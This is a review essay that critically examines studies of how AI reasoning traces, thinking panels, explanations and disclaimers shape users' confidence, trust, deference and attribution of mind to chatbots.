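Fernandes and colleagues favour an explanation based on fluency, the ease with which people take something in. People often judge how well they know something by this ease. That is reasonable when they are recalling a fact they learned themselves, but it misleads them when someone else has made the text clear. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites Koriat and Bjork (2005), who found strong overconfidence when material felt fluent. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) makes the related argument that quick, fluent AI answers remove the signs of difficulty that normally prompt people to check themselves.

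On this account, the model's trace presents an orderly argument that is easy to follow, so the reader finds the exchange pleasant and feels that she has grasped the problem. She then takes that feeling as evidence that she answered correctly. One participant wrote that the AI "guided me step by step" and increased their confidence in choosing the right answer.

To test this, the researchers used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through something in between:

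indirect effect = effect of traces on enjoyment × association between enjoyment and overestimation

"Enjoyment" means the rating for interest, excitement and novelty. Full traces raised it by 0.45 standard deviations, and each additional standard deviation of enjoyment was associated with 0.15 standard deviations more overestimation. The indirect effect through enjoyment was therefore about 0.067 standard deviations, or roughly 0.14 questions, which is about a fifth of the full-trace group's 0.70-question increase in overestimation. The indirect effect for summaries was almost the same. The researchers describe the effect of summaries as fully mediated, though summaries had no clear overall effect on overestimation. Trust had no clear indirect effect once the model included enjoyment, but people who trusted the AI more also tended to enjoy it more (r = 0.65), so the analysis can't separate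 the two well.

### Why the analysis can't establish the mechanism

The researchers assigned people to traces at random, but nobody assigned them to enjoy the task. The second half of the calculation is therefore only a correlation, and a correlation can produce an indirect effect where no mechanism exists. In this made-up example, half the participants give high ratings to everything, and all of them score 6:

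| | Enjoyment without a trace | Enjoyment with a trace | Own estimate, with or without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous raters | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Strict raters | 0 | 1 | 7 |

The trace raises everyone's enjoyment by 1. Among people in the same condition, each extra point of enjoyment goes with one more point of overestimation. The indirect effect is 1 × 1 = 1 question, yet the trace hasn't changed anyone's estimate. (The analysis would also report a direct effect of −1, which cancels it.)

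Something like this may have happened in the real experiment. People who said they plan, monitor and evaluate their thinking when they use AI were also more confident (r = 0.33) and overestimated themselves more (r = 0.18). They may have given higher ratings on every scale. Participants also rated their enjoyment after the task, so believing they had done well may have led them to rate it as more enjoyable, rather than the other way around.

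Another problem is that the fluency account predicts higher self-estimates, but the outcome was overestimation, which also rises when scores fall. People who enjoyed using the AI may have copied more of its wrong answers, which would link enjoyment to overestimation even if they had no feeling of understanding. Full traces also left average self-estimates unchanged, so the account works only if something else lowered them by about as much as enjoyment raised them.

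Nobody measured fluency itself, either. Watching an AI appear to think may be interesting because it is new, and a long, confusing trace can be interesting without being easy to read. People enjoyed full traces and summaries almost equally (1.32 and 1.31), although some found the full traces hard to read.

Some features of traces may reduce confidence. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of ways to display traces, some participants reported more doubt after seeing repeated self-checks and hesitation in the trace. Most of the others said they trusted the answer more because they understood it better. The questions were too easy to test overconfidence, since participants correctly judged 17 of 18 answers with the raw trace.

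A better test would vary fluency directly while keeping the length of the trace fixed, as Fernandes and colleagues suggest. Removing the hesitations would make a trace smoother, but would also remove information about the model's uncertainty. Changing only the typeface or layout could make the trace easier to read without changing the content. If people gave higher estimates with the easier version but scored the same, fluency would be a much more convincing explanation.

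## Do visible reasoning traces make people attribute thought to the machine?

A trace might win people's trust by being easy to read. It also reads as if someone were thinking, and readers who believe that someone is may give the answer more credit. Researchers study this by asking about competence (for instance, whether "the chatbot was capable"), empathy (whether it "sympathized with me") and thought (how far a system can reason or plan). These questions measure different beliefs, and people can easily say yes to one and no to another. Most would call a calculator competent without believing that it thinks, and a printed card can seem sympathetic to someone who knows that it has no feelings.

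### From a trace to deference

Lack and colleagues argue that traces can lead people to hand over their own judgement. Their argument has three steps:

1. Traces contain cues of human thought, such as first-person wording and an ordered series of steps.
2. These cues invite readers to see the system as something that thinks, which makes it a conceivable candidate for tasks that need judgement, such as interpreting a contract.
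3. Readers who also believe that this thinker knows more or judges better than they do let its conclusion replace their own.

Lack and colleagues call anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to things that aren't human, "a vehicle, not a driver" of deference. On their account, seeing a mind in a machine makes it possible to defer to it but doesn't cause deference, which comes from perceived authority, for instance a belief that the machine is more expert or more objective than they are. Lack and colleagues also say that traces don't necessarily increase deference.

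Lack and colleagues use "deference" to mean that a person stops weighing the evidence and adopts the AI's view. Suppose a doctor thinks a rash is harmless and an AI warns of cancer. She defers if she simply accepts the warning, but not if she treats it as one more piece of evidence. Lack and colleagues see deference in a medical study where an explanation contradicted known facts and some participants said, "the model must know something I don't".

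The evidence is much stronger for some of the three steps than for others. Anyone can confirm the first by reading a few traces. For the second, Lack and colleagues cite no experiment that tested whether people who read traces attributed a mind to the machine. For the third, they rely mainly on medical studies of other kinds of explanation. In those studies, explanations changed how much weight clinicians gave to AI advice but didn't necessarily help them tell right advice from wrong. The reader's expertise also seems to matter. In dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, lay people who saw explanations were more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its incorrect advice. This fits the idea that people defer to a source they think knows more than they do, but it doesn't show that they believed the source could think.

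Lack and colleagues go too far when they call anthropomorphism the "required frame" for deference. As they note, many people let a calculator replace their own arithmetic, and they don't have to see a mind in it to do so. The paper is about harder tasks, but someone could also follow a chatbot's legal advice simply because its earlier advice turned out well. If people can defer for such reasons, taking the human-like wording out of traces would remove only one reason for deference.

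The argument is more convincing about what people expect of a system on new tasks. A radiologist who reads chest scans well probably knows a good deal about other illnesses, because her skill rests on general abilities and training. A program that detects pneumonia well may fail on rarer diseases. Lack and colleagues use the term "fallacy of composition" for inferring broad competence from success at a narrow task. They suggest that people may commit it more readily when they attribute human-like abilities to the program, because in humans those abilities carry over between tasks. This is plausible but still a hypothesis.

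### The words "thinking" and "reasoning"

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask the field to stop calling a model's intermediate text "reasoning" or "thinking". Their question is whether the text leads to the answer in any logical way. They don't try to settle whether models reason as humans do, which they consider hard to determine.

They begin with how developers train reasoning models. In the method behind DeepSeek-R1, the model generates intermediate text and then an answer, and a program checks the answer. Training then makes outputs with correct answers more likely. The program doesn't check the intermediate steps, so a model can learn to generate text that helps it reach right answers even if the text isn't a sound argument for them. The text may still contain "hmm" and "wait a minute" because the model learned from human writing.

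Kambhampati and colleagues support this with their own experiments on small models trained to find paths through mazes. For some models, they paired each maze in the training data with the search record from a different maze. These models did about as well as models trained on the right records, and sometimes better. Another model, trained on complicated mazes, often produced an extremely long trace when given an open space with nothing between start and goal, in many cases continuing until it reached its length limit. A reader who took the length of the trace as a sign of effort would have mistaken a very easy problem for a hard one.

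The researchers also found that other models trained on DeepSeek-R1's long, meandering traces became more accurate than those trained on tidier, checkable ones. But people rated R1's traces the hardest to interpret. A company that polishes traces for readers may therefore be adding something the model doesn't need.

These are good reasons to doubt that a trace is a valid proof, but they don't settle whether to call it reasoning, since a student who gets a proof wrong has still reasoned, though badly. The swapped records are a stronger argument against calling it reasoning, because nobody would say that a student had reasoned about one problem if all her working belonged to another. However, a small model trained only on mazes may use its intermediate text differently from a general language model. In a mediation analysis, Zaman and Srivastava found that the wording of a general model's trace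 helped change its answer.

An "aha" in a reasoning trace is weak evidence of insight, but it probably isn't meaningless. DeepSeek pointed to the word in R1's traces as a sign of sudden insight. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a person who says "aha" has undergone an internal change, whereas the model has only added a token to the text it reads next. But the model still has to compute which token to add, and that computation could detect that an earlier step was wrong. In the traces that Boppana and colleagues studied, such moments were more common when the answer was still unsettled.

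Kambhampati and colleagues also claim that showing users a trace or its summary, rather than the answer alone, makes them more likely to accept wrong answers. They cite Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati's study of exam problems, but participants in that study accepted no more wrong answers with traces or summaries than without them.

The case for keeping words such as "reasoning" is mainly practical. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which is treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals because this is the best way to predict what it will do. A chess player does this when she assumes that her computer "wants" to protect its queen, even if she doesn't believe that it wants anything. Lack and colleagues likewise accept that such words may help users to understand a system's behaviour and delegate tasks to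 it effectively. They also think it is generally reasonable for a new field with no settled vocabulary to borrow terms from older ones.

The alternative terms have drawbacks too. "Intermediate tokens", the phrase Kambhampati and colleagues prefer, is accurate but gives an ordinary user no idea why the text is there. Their other term, "derivational trace", still suggests that the answer derives from the steps, which is disputed. A new label would also leave the first-person sentences in the trace unchanged. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that even the remark that ChatGPT "says" something presents it as a speaker.

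A sensible compromise is to use "reasoning" for what the text does and to make claims about minds separately. Researchers can test the claim "the model generates intermediate steps that can affect its answer" by changing the steps, but they need other evidence for "the model understands the problem." Researchers would also need to test whether users keep the two claims apart. Studies have varied how language models are presented to people, for example with videos that introduce them as machines or as companions, but that is a much bigger change than replacing the word "thinking" on a screen.

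### What a "thinking" panel changes

Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, tested what happens when a chatbot appears to think before it gives advice. They had 234 people in the United States describe two personal problems to a chatbot, a habit they wanted to improve and a difficult feeling. The chatbot answered each with a short suggestion. 77 people saw no "thinking", while the others first saw a panel of it for five seconds. The text stressed empathy for 77 of them, for example by describing the chatbot's aim to provide "a safe and supportive environment", and expert guidance and reliable evidence for the other 80.

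This text was one or two sentences that the researchers had GPT-4o write about the chatbot's values and intentions, not a reasoning trace. They used the same prompt for the suggestions in all three groups, so any difference in the ratings should come from the display and not from better advice. After each conversation, participants rated empathy from 0 to 100, and warmth and competence from 1 to 7.

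| Average rating | No thinking | Supportive thinking | Expert thinking | p for any difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 35.2 | 49.1 | 39.2 | 0.003 |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 61.7 | 65.4 | 71.6 | 0.04 |
| Overall empathy (0–100) | 45.8 | 55.6 | 52.2 | 0.03 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.01 | 4.71 | 4.22 | 0.009 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.19 | 5.29 | 5.58 | 0.14 |

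(For overall empathy, Cox and colleagues print p = 0.0033, the same value as for emotional responsiveness. Their test statistic, F = 3.48, gives about 0.03.)

Displaying supportive thinking made the chatbot seem warmer and more empathic than displaying no thinking. Expert thinking raised only the rating for understanding and trust. Cox and colleagues also write that thinking displays shaped how competent the chatbot seemed. They base this on comments from people who saw expert thinking and called the chatbot logical or competent, but the competence ratings did not differ significantly.

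Unsurprisingly, people found a chatbot warmer after reading that it aimed to be supportive. The same sentences might have had as much effect in an ordinary reply, without any suggestion that the chatbot was thinking. The pause may also have contributed, because people in the no-thinking group didn't wait the extra five seconds. One participant wrote that the chatbot "was really processing before responding which gave me confidence". The study could have measured the effect of the pause alone by adding a group that waited five seconds in front of an empty panel.

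After both conversations, Cox and colleagues also asked participants about their belief in chatbots' intelligence and feelings. This comes closer to measuring mind attribution than the other ratings do, and the answers did not differ significantly between the three groups. The researchers used the question to check that the groups were comparable, because people with stronger beliefs of this kind might respond differently to a chatbot. But the thinking display could already have changed those beliefs by the time participants answered, so the result also serves as a test of the display's effect. Two short exchanges may be too little to change a general opinion about chatbots. The question also doesn't measure whether people thought this particular chatbot had considered their problem.

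Some participants evidently attributed thought to the chatbot. One person who saw supportive thinking wrote that it "was deliberating my circumstances", and several others called it human or compared it to a friend. Those who saw expert thinking more often compared it to a search engine or a textbook. So a visible thinking panel doesn't always make a system seem more human, and the panel's content probably matters a good deal. The panel also raised expectations, and some participants in both thinking groups felt let down when a short, generic suggestion followed.

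### Empathy in six words

In a second experiment, described in *Using a Secondary Channel to Display the Internal Empathic Resonance*, Schmidmaier, Rupp and Mayer (2025) had 188 people talk to a chatbot about a difficult situation with another person. Before each reply, GPT-4o-mini generated an "inner thought" of at most six words, such as "Longing for connection is painful". It did this for every participant, but only half saw the thoughts. Both groups therefore got replies from the same model with the same instructions, which makes this a cleaner comparison than many experiments with real traces.

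People who saw the chatbot's thoughts gave it a median empathy rating of 74.0 out of 100, compared with 64.5 for those who didn't (p = 0.022). Schmidmaier and colleagues report this 9.5-point difference as a 14.7% increase and describe the effect as small. Cox and colleagues used the same empathy scale and found a similar difference of 9.8 points between supportive thinking and no thinking, though they reported means instead of medians.

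A higher score on this scale doesn't necessarily mean that people believed the chatbot had a mind. One of the scale's statements is "The chatbot expressed emotions." Someone who has just read "That makes me feel frustrated" can agree with this statement and still be sure that the program feels nothing. Agreeing with other statements, such as that the chatbot understood the user's intentions, comes closer to attributing a mind to it. Schmidmaier and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether participants took the texts to represent the system's internal states.

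The designers instructed the model to write about its feelings in the first person and gave "That makes me sad" as an example, so a participant who read such a sentence had no evidence that the chatbot was sad. Schmidmaier and colleagues recommend presenting the texts as a design feature and avoiding wording that claims actual emotions.

### Seeing colours in a grey picture

Explanations can also change how competent a system looks, and *The Illusion of Competence* compared this impression with what the system could do. The researchers asked AI models questions about pictures, which the models received either in colour or in greyscale. Participants always saw the colour version and didn't know about the change. The researchers used only questions that a model answered correctly with the colour picture and wrongly with the grey one, so they could trace the mistakes to the missing colour.

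Eighty people saw only the answers, and another 80 also saw a sentence of explanation. Each person judged 32 cases and rated from 1 to 5 whether the system correctly identified colours, shapes and materials, whether it understood the scene, and how competent it was overall. The researchers expected the explanations to reveal the fault, so that when the pictures were grey, people who read the explanations would lower their rating for colours and keep the others fairly stable.

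Explanations generally made the system look more competent, whether or not it was performing well, and did not help people judge its limits more accurately. One example suggests why. A model was given a grey version of a photograph and asked what season it showed. It answered "fall" and explained that the trees were green and the grass was dry. The model had no colour information, so "green" must have been a guess based on what trees usually look like. But a reader who sees green trees in the colour version takes the word as a sign that the system can detect colour.

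This is stronger evidence of an illusion than a rise in trust would be, because the researchers knew that the colours were missing. The result still calls for some caution, because each participant saw a mixture of several models with grey and colour pictures, so someone who began to suspect a problem with colours could soon meet a case where the system named them correctly. The group with explanations also first rated how fluent each explanation was and whether it fitted the answer and the picture, which may have affected their later ratings. The explanations were single sentences that justified an answer, and the ratings concerned what the system could recognise, so the experiment doesn't show that long traces have the same effect, or that anyone believed the system thought.

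### A rationale that didn't make the assistant seem smarter

*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found no such gain. The researchers showed 270 Reddit users a post about COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant beside it. The assistant gave either a summary alone or a summary with topic tags and a fact-check. About half the participants also saw a panel headed "Why this analysis", which briefly explained the assistant's output.

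The panel did not reliably raise ratings of the assistant's intelligence (β = −0.018, p = 0.77) or of how much it seemed like a person (β = 0.089, p = 0.16). The second scale used statements such as "The AI assistant has its own personality." A rough calculation from these figures shows how large an effect the experiment could have missed:

| Effect of the rationale | Difference in standard deviations | Approximate 95% interval |
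|---|---|---|
| Perceived intelligence | −0.04 | −0.28 to 0.21 |
| Seeming like a person | 0.18 | −0.07 to 0.42 |

The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence against a large rise in perceived intelligence, but it doesn't rule out a modest rise in how human the assistant seemed. Some people also missed the panel. Of those who had it on their screen, 75.4% later said the assistant had explained its outputs.

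The results may differ from those of the picture experiment because of what people saw without an explanation. In the picture experiment, they saw only a one-word answer such as "fall", so even a single sentence gave them much more to judge by. The Reddit assistant already displayed a written summary, so another short paragraph may have added little. The rationale also appeared beside the finished output, with nothing to suggest that the assistant was still thinking. The Reddit study is good evidence that explanations don't always make an AI look smarter, but it is less informative about a trace that unfolds in the first person before the answer.

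None of these four experiments showed people a model's actual reasoning trace and asked whether the model had reasoned. They offer no direct evidence on saliency maps either. The experiments in which people used maps to predict a classifier's results measured what people learned about its behaviour, not whether they thought it had a mind.

### Does attributing a mind go with trust?

Even if traces make people attribute thought to a machine, this matters for reliance only if those people also follow its advice more. Mao and colleagues asked participants about three kinds of trust and calculated how each was related to perceived intelligence and to seeing the assistant as a person. In the table, 0 means no relationship, and each figure was calculated with the other belief held constant.

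| Trust that the assistant | Perceived intelligence | Seeming like a person |
|---|---|---|
| is able to do the task | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| is honest and principled | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| has the user's interests at heart | 0.36 | 0.34 |

Seeming like a person was clearly related only to the belief that the assistant was on the user's side, which could matter a lot to someone who confides in a chatbot. People who found the assistant more like a person were not noticeably more confident in its ability, which fits the idea that anthropomorphism doesn't by itself drive deference. However, all these ratings came from one survey, and thinking that an assistant is intelligent is nearly the same as thinking that it is able, so some of the strong relationship in the first row is to be expected.

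How people use advice is a better test. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), 410 US adults answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change theirs. The advice actually came from people who had done the task earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy. It was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as the participants were, so following it hardly changed their scores. It differed from their answers on about 15 of the 40 questions, and they switched on about nine of those.

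Participants rated how conscious ChatGPT was, from 1 to 100, either before or after this task. About 43% chose the lowest rating, and the median was 6. Participants also rated its capacity for 20 mental states. The researchers grouped ten of these, such as fear and happiness, under experience, and the other ten, such as reasoning, planning and knowing, under intelligence.

People who considered ChatGPT more conscious were not more willing to take its advice. The correlation was slightly negative (r = −0.10), and the data favoured no relationship over a positive one by about 50 to 1. People who gave ChatGPT higher ratings for experience also tended to take its advice slightly less, while those who gave it higher ratings for intelligence tended to take it much more.

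People who considered ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (r = 0.25), but they didn't follow it more often in the task. This is a reason for caution about the thinking displays that raised ratings for understanding and trust, because neither Cox and colleagues nor Schmidmaier and colleagues measured whether people followed the chatbot's advice.

These findings fit part of Lack and colleagues' argument, because people followed the advice of a machine they considered intelligent and not one they considered sentient. But participants saw no traces, and the researchers didn't manipulate their beliefs about the machine, so the link between perceived intelligence and taking advice could have another cause. For example, people who had often received good answers from ChatGPT might both rate it as more intelligent and take its advice.

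The intelligence score also can't separate Lack and colleagues' vehicle from their driver, because it combines the capacity to reason, which makes ChatGPT a thinker, with knowledge, which makes it an authority. Someone deciding whether Colombia has more people than Germany might accept ChatGPT's choice because she believes it reasons, or only because she assumes it has the population figures.

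## Does telling people what an explanation can show change its effect?

If an explanation leads people to believe something it doesn't support, the easiest remedy is to tell them so. Many chatbots already display a warning that answers may be wrong. But someone can take that warning seriously, confirm that the answer is right, and still believe without good grounds that the trace shows how the model reached it.

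Epistemic framing means telling users how certain an output is, or what an explanation can and cannot show. It comes in at least four kinds, each concerning a different belief.

| Framing | Example | Belief it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about the answer | "This answer may be inaccurate." | The answer is right |
| Statement of the model's limits | "Blurring the photo can change the result." | The model works well on cases like this |
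| Statement about faithfulness | "This text may not show how the model reached its answer." | The explanation describes the computation |
| Wording about what the system is | "This is a machine that predicts words." | The system thinks |

Showing the same warning under every answer can't by itself help people tell right answers from wrong ones. It can make them more cautious about everything, or it can prompt them to check, which they do mainly when checking is easy. A fall in trust after a warning therefore doesn't prove that the warning helped.

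### Warnings about the answer

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) collected 378 sets of ratings from 52 people, who read short paragraphs of advice about finance, health or AI. Each paragraph had either no disclaimer or one in ordinary type at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. The AI disclaimer warned that the information "may be inaccurate or incomplete", while the finance and health disclaimers stated only that the text wasn't financial or medical advice. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted each paragraph, how likely it was to be correct, and how much the disclaimer had influenced them.

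Todkar's data don't support the claim in the paper's subtitle that AI disclaimers "create overconfidence". Of the 378 responses, 99 were to paragraphs without a disclaimer, but he doesn't report whether people trusted those paragraphs more or less than the others. He also doesn't compare people's confidence with their accuracy, so he has no measure of overconfidence.

He does compare the ratings of influence:

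| Disclaimer | Influence on opinion (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.12 |
| Ordinary type at the end | 3.23 |
| Bold at the end | 3.40 |
| Banner at the top | 3.26 |

The differences were not significant, and they mean little. In the first row, people reported a moderate influence from a disclaimer that wasn't there. They may have been thinking of disclaimers on earlier paragraphs or just picked the middle of the scale. Also, with 24 combinations of conditions and 24 paragraphs, each combination apparently had its own paragraph, so any difference could be due to the text rather than the conditions.

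Todkar's idea that a disclaimer can backfire comes from participants' comments. One participant said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, and trusted the information more as a result. This could well happen, but a few comments can't show how often it does.

A reasoning trace can also contain signs of doubt. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether these make readers more critical. They had 800 people each read one chain of reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Some chains were sound, while in others the researchers had left out a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They also varied the tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in the hedged version and "definitely" and "obvious" in the confident one. The hedging is closest to a warning about the answer,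 but it is part of the explanation.

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny, but it may instead have made people less willing to report any error, without making them worse at telling flawed chains from sound ones. Across the three tones, people reported an error in 46% of cases on average. They reported errors in 58% of the flawed chains and 16% of the sound ones, so the tone figures evidently include sound chains, where reporting an error is a false alarm. However, the researchers found the largest effect for missing steps, which suggests that people overlooked at least some real errors.

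The tone had no significant effect on trust, but the experiment was too small to rule out the effect we might expect if people missed more errors. Among people who read flawed chains, those who missed the error rated their trust 1.13 points higher than those who noticed it. Even if missing the error caused that whole difference, a 10-percentage-point drop in the share of people who report errors would raise average trust by only about 0.11 points. All participants also had to say whether the reasoning contained an error before they rated their trust, which may have made them more critical than usual. Every participant read a chain, so the results can't show whether hedging reduces an effect of the chain itself.

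### Telling people where the model fails

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested statements about a model's limits on 418 people in the UK. The participants judged an AI that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of skin. For each of 15 photographs they saw the AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a saliency map. They then rated their trust in the prediction from 0 to 100. Before they started, each of five groups got a different introduction:

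| Introduction | Average trust in the predictions |
|---|---|
| No examples | 66.8 |
| Two confident predictions | 69.8 |
| Two unconfident predictions | 71.3 |
| One of each | 71.2 |
| One of each, plus the model's limits | 73.1 |

The last group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction and its saliency map, even though the skin was the same. This group trusted the predictions most, and significantly more than the group without examples, although one would expect what they learned to lower their trust.

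The last group also saw examples, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the statement of limits. The fair comparison is with people who saw the same kinds of examples but no statement. Trust was only 1.9 points higher with the statement (p = 0.42), with a rough 95% interval from −3 to 7. So the statement may have raised trust a little or done nothing, and it probably didn't lower trust by much. Ventura and colleagues write that limitation disclosure affected how well trust matched the AI's performance, but that conclusion also comes mainly from comparing the last group with the group that saw no examples.

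They also conclude that the photographs people saw mattered much more than the introduction, but the comparison behind this is misleading. Each participant saw one of five sets of photographs, and the AI did better on some sets than on others. The sets explained about 31% of the variation in how far people's trust was from the AI's performance, and the introductions explained another 3%. Suppose everyone rates their trust at 70, and the AI is right 70% of the time on one set and 90% on another. Trust will be 0 points off for the first set and 20 points off for the second, so the set will explain all of the variation even though everyone's trust is the same. The sets and introductions explained the trust ratings themselves about equally, with the sets accounting for 6.4% of the variation and the introductions another 5.4%.

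All five groups also read that AI and humans may use very different methods to reach a prediction, but that this doesn't affect the prediction's validity. That reassurance could have weakened the statement of limits. Because everyone saw saliency maps, the study can't show whether the statement changed the maps' effect. The statement also didn't say that a map might misrepresent the model. If blurring a photograph changes both the prediction and the map, the map could still be describing an unstable model faithfully.

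Another approach is to show people a model's limits directly. A language model picks each word at random from a range of likely ones, so it can give different answers to the same question, but a chatbot normally displays only one. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) had 19 people, nearly all of them students, read one GPT-4 answer, a set of ten answers, and another set of ten with similar passages marked in colour. Participants rated their trust and how human the system seemed after each condition, and neither rating differed significantly between conditions. With so few people, the study could reliably detect only large changes.

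Interviewees interpreted variation between the model's answers in opposite ways. One concluded from the conflicting answers that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another thought the different answers made the model look knowledgeable, and a third found them lifelike. Several took agreement between the answers as a sign that the model was reliable.

Reading several answers to the same question can mislead people. In one puzzle, Keira and Clarissa have brothers, Olive has a sister, Keira is the oldest in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. The question is who has an elder brother. The answer is Clarissa, because she has a brother and is the youngest. Swoopes and colleagues print a set of ten answers, and eight of them begin by naming Keira. Someone who went by the majority would be more confident in the wrong answer after reading all ten than after reading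 one.

### Machine, tool or companion

Some wording describes only what kind of thing the system is, not its answer or explanation. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 470 participants watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. The first video explained how language models generate text, the second explained what they are useful for, and the third described them as possible companions with intentions of their own. All participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired.

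| Average rating (1 to 7) | Companion video | The other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the companion video mentioned, and it appeared again in a new sample nine months later. But people who watched the video presenting models as machines didn't attribute less of a mind to them than people who saw no video. It seems easier to persuade people that a model has a mind than that it doesn't, at least with a five-minute video. People who watched any of the videos were more confident in their ratings than people who watched none, so a message about what AI is can make people surer of their opinion without changing it.

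The companion video did not make people trust language models more. Its viewers gave the lowest average trust rating of the four groups (4.31 out of 7), and viewers of the tool video gave the highest (4.77). Similarly, Colombatto and colleagues found that people who considered ChatGPT more conscious didn't follow its advice more often.

In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested whether the videos changed what people do. They gave 604 people eight difficult factual questions with answers from Theta, the fictional AI that Kim and colleagues had used. Each answer came with a post-hoc explanation. Half of the answers were wrong and half of the explanations contradicted themselves, with all four combinations included.

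The videos did not significantly change how often people agreed with Theta overall, which was between 74% and 77% in all four groups. But they did change how people responded to contradictions. Across all the groups, agreement fell from 85% with consistent explanations to 62% with contradictory ones. Among people who had seen the machine video, it fell from 87% to 57%, a significantly larger drop than in the no-video group (p = 0.004).

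This is the best evidence in these studies that framing can change how people use an explanation, because the message mattered more for one kind of explanation than for another. The message didn't necessarily help people find the right answer, since a contradictory explanation was as likely to come with a right answer as with a wrong one. In daily use, contradictions probably are a warning sign, and a habit of noticing them could help. The machine video also didn't cover faithfulness. A trace can be consistent and still leave out the professor's hint that decided the answer, and readers looking for contradictions won't find anything wrong.

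### Saying that the explanation may be wrong

People can seldom judge from an explanation alone whether it is faithful, so a statement about faithfulness gives them information they would usually lack. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), most participants said the explanations looked reasonable, even when the explanations obviously didn't focus on the faces in the pictures. Participants rated random explanations 4.71 out of 7, only slightly lower than the 5.37 they gave good ones, and faulty explanations didn't significantly lower their trust in the model's predictions.

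People sometimes react to a poor explanation even when no one has warned them about it. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared explanations that closely matched a classifier's behaviour with ones that didn't. For a classifier with medium accuracy (76%), the poorly matching explanations lowered reported trust, while the closely matching ones did not significantly lower it. That experiment varied the explanations themselves, whereas telling people how faithful an explanation is changes only what they know about it.

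In the bail experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, many law students were fooled even though all the students had been warned that the explanations showed only correlations. The warning may still have reduced the number fooled, but there was no unwarned group for comparison.

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, came closer to a proper test. They recruited 22 computer science students and 22 doctors, and explained to them what a faithfulness score means. The score is the share of slightly altered inputs for which the explanation and the model give the same or nearly the same output. (Strictly, it measures fidelity.) Participants then saw pictures with saliency maps and said whether they would recommend or reject the model behind each one. The researchers drew the maps by hand and made up the scores, which let them combine the two freely:

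| | Map highlights what experts look for | Map highlights something else |
|---|---|---|
| Score about 0.95 | A good sign for the model | A bad sign for the model |
| Score about 0.05 | Little evidence either way | Little evidence either way |

The cells show that a careful user should give a lot of weight to whether the map highlights the right features when the score is high. If the score is low, she should ignore the map and rely on what else she knows, which in this study was that every model was 97% accurate.

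Han and colleagues used three tasks to compare experts with laypeople. In the first, the doctors already knew how to tell two lung conditions apart on X-rays, and the students didn't. In the second, the researchers taught only the students to tell male from female monarch butterflies, so the doctors were the laypeople. In the third, they taught both groups to tell monarchs from a similar species.

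Neither experts nor laypeople followed the recommendations in the table. Experts trusted models whose maps highlighted the features they knew to be important, whatever the score, so a map could still sway a doctor who had just seen a score of 0.05. Laypeople's trust in the model tended to rise and fall with the score, although not all of those results were significant. But a low score is a reason to distrust the map, and laypeople distrusted the model. They may have read the score as a rating of the AI. If so, people may take a statement about faithfulness as a warning about the answer, and reject good answers because of it.

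The laypeople's results need particular caution. Han and colleagues kept only those who misclassified all four pictures in a task. Someone guessing between two options would do that only one time in 16, so the rule probably excluded most people who didn't know the answer. The researchers also corrected for running 36 tests, but they give the threshold as 0.0001, when 0.05 ÷ 36 is 0.0014. Some of the laypeople's results may have missed significance only because of this stricter threshold.

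The study also had no group without a score and no group without a map, so it shows how people respond to a high score compared with a low one, but not whether telling people about faithfulness is better than telling them nothing. A score for each map is more useful than any general statement a company could print under all of its explanations, because users can see from the score which maps to ignore.

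### Asking for an answer first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, used "cognitive forcing" to change what people do with an explanation, whereas framing changes what they know about it. One form of cognitive forcing makes users commit to their own answer before they see the AI's advice. According to Ventura and colleagues' summary of the evidence, cognitive forcing reduces overreliance, even when the AI also provides explanations, and can improve how well the person and the AI perform together.

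Having users choose an answer before they see the AI's could work better than only warning them that the AI may be wrong, because it gives them something to compare the AI's answer with. A user who has chosen B notices at once when the AI's explanation supports C, and has a specific reason to look for the mistake. Dual explanations, which give reasons for and against an answer, may help in a similar way by giving the reader an alternative to consider.

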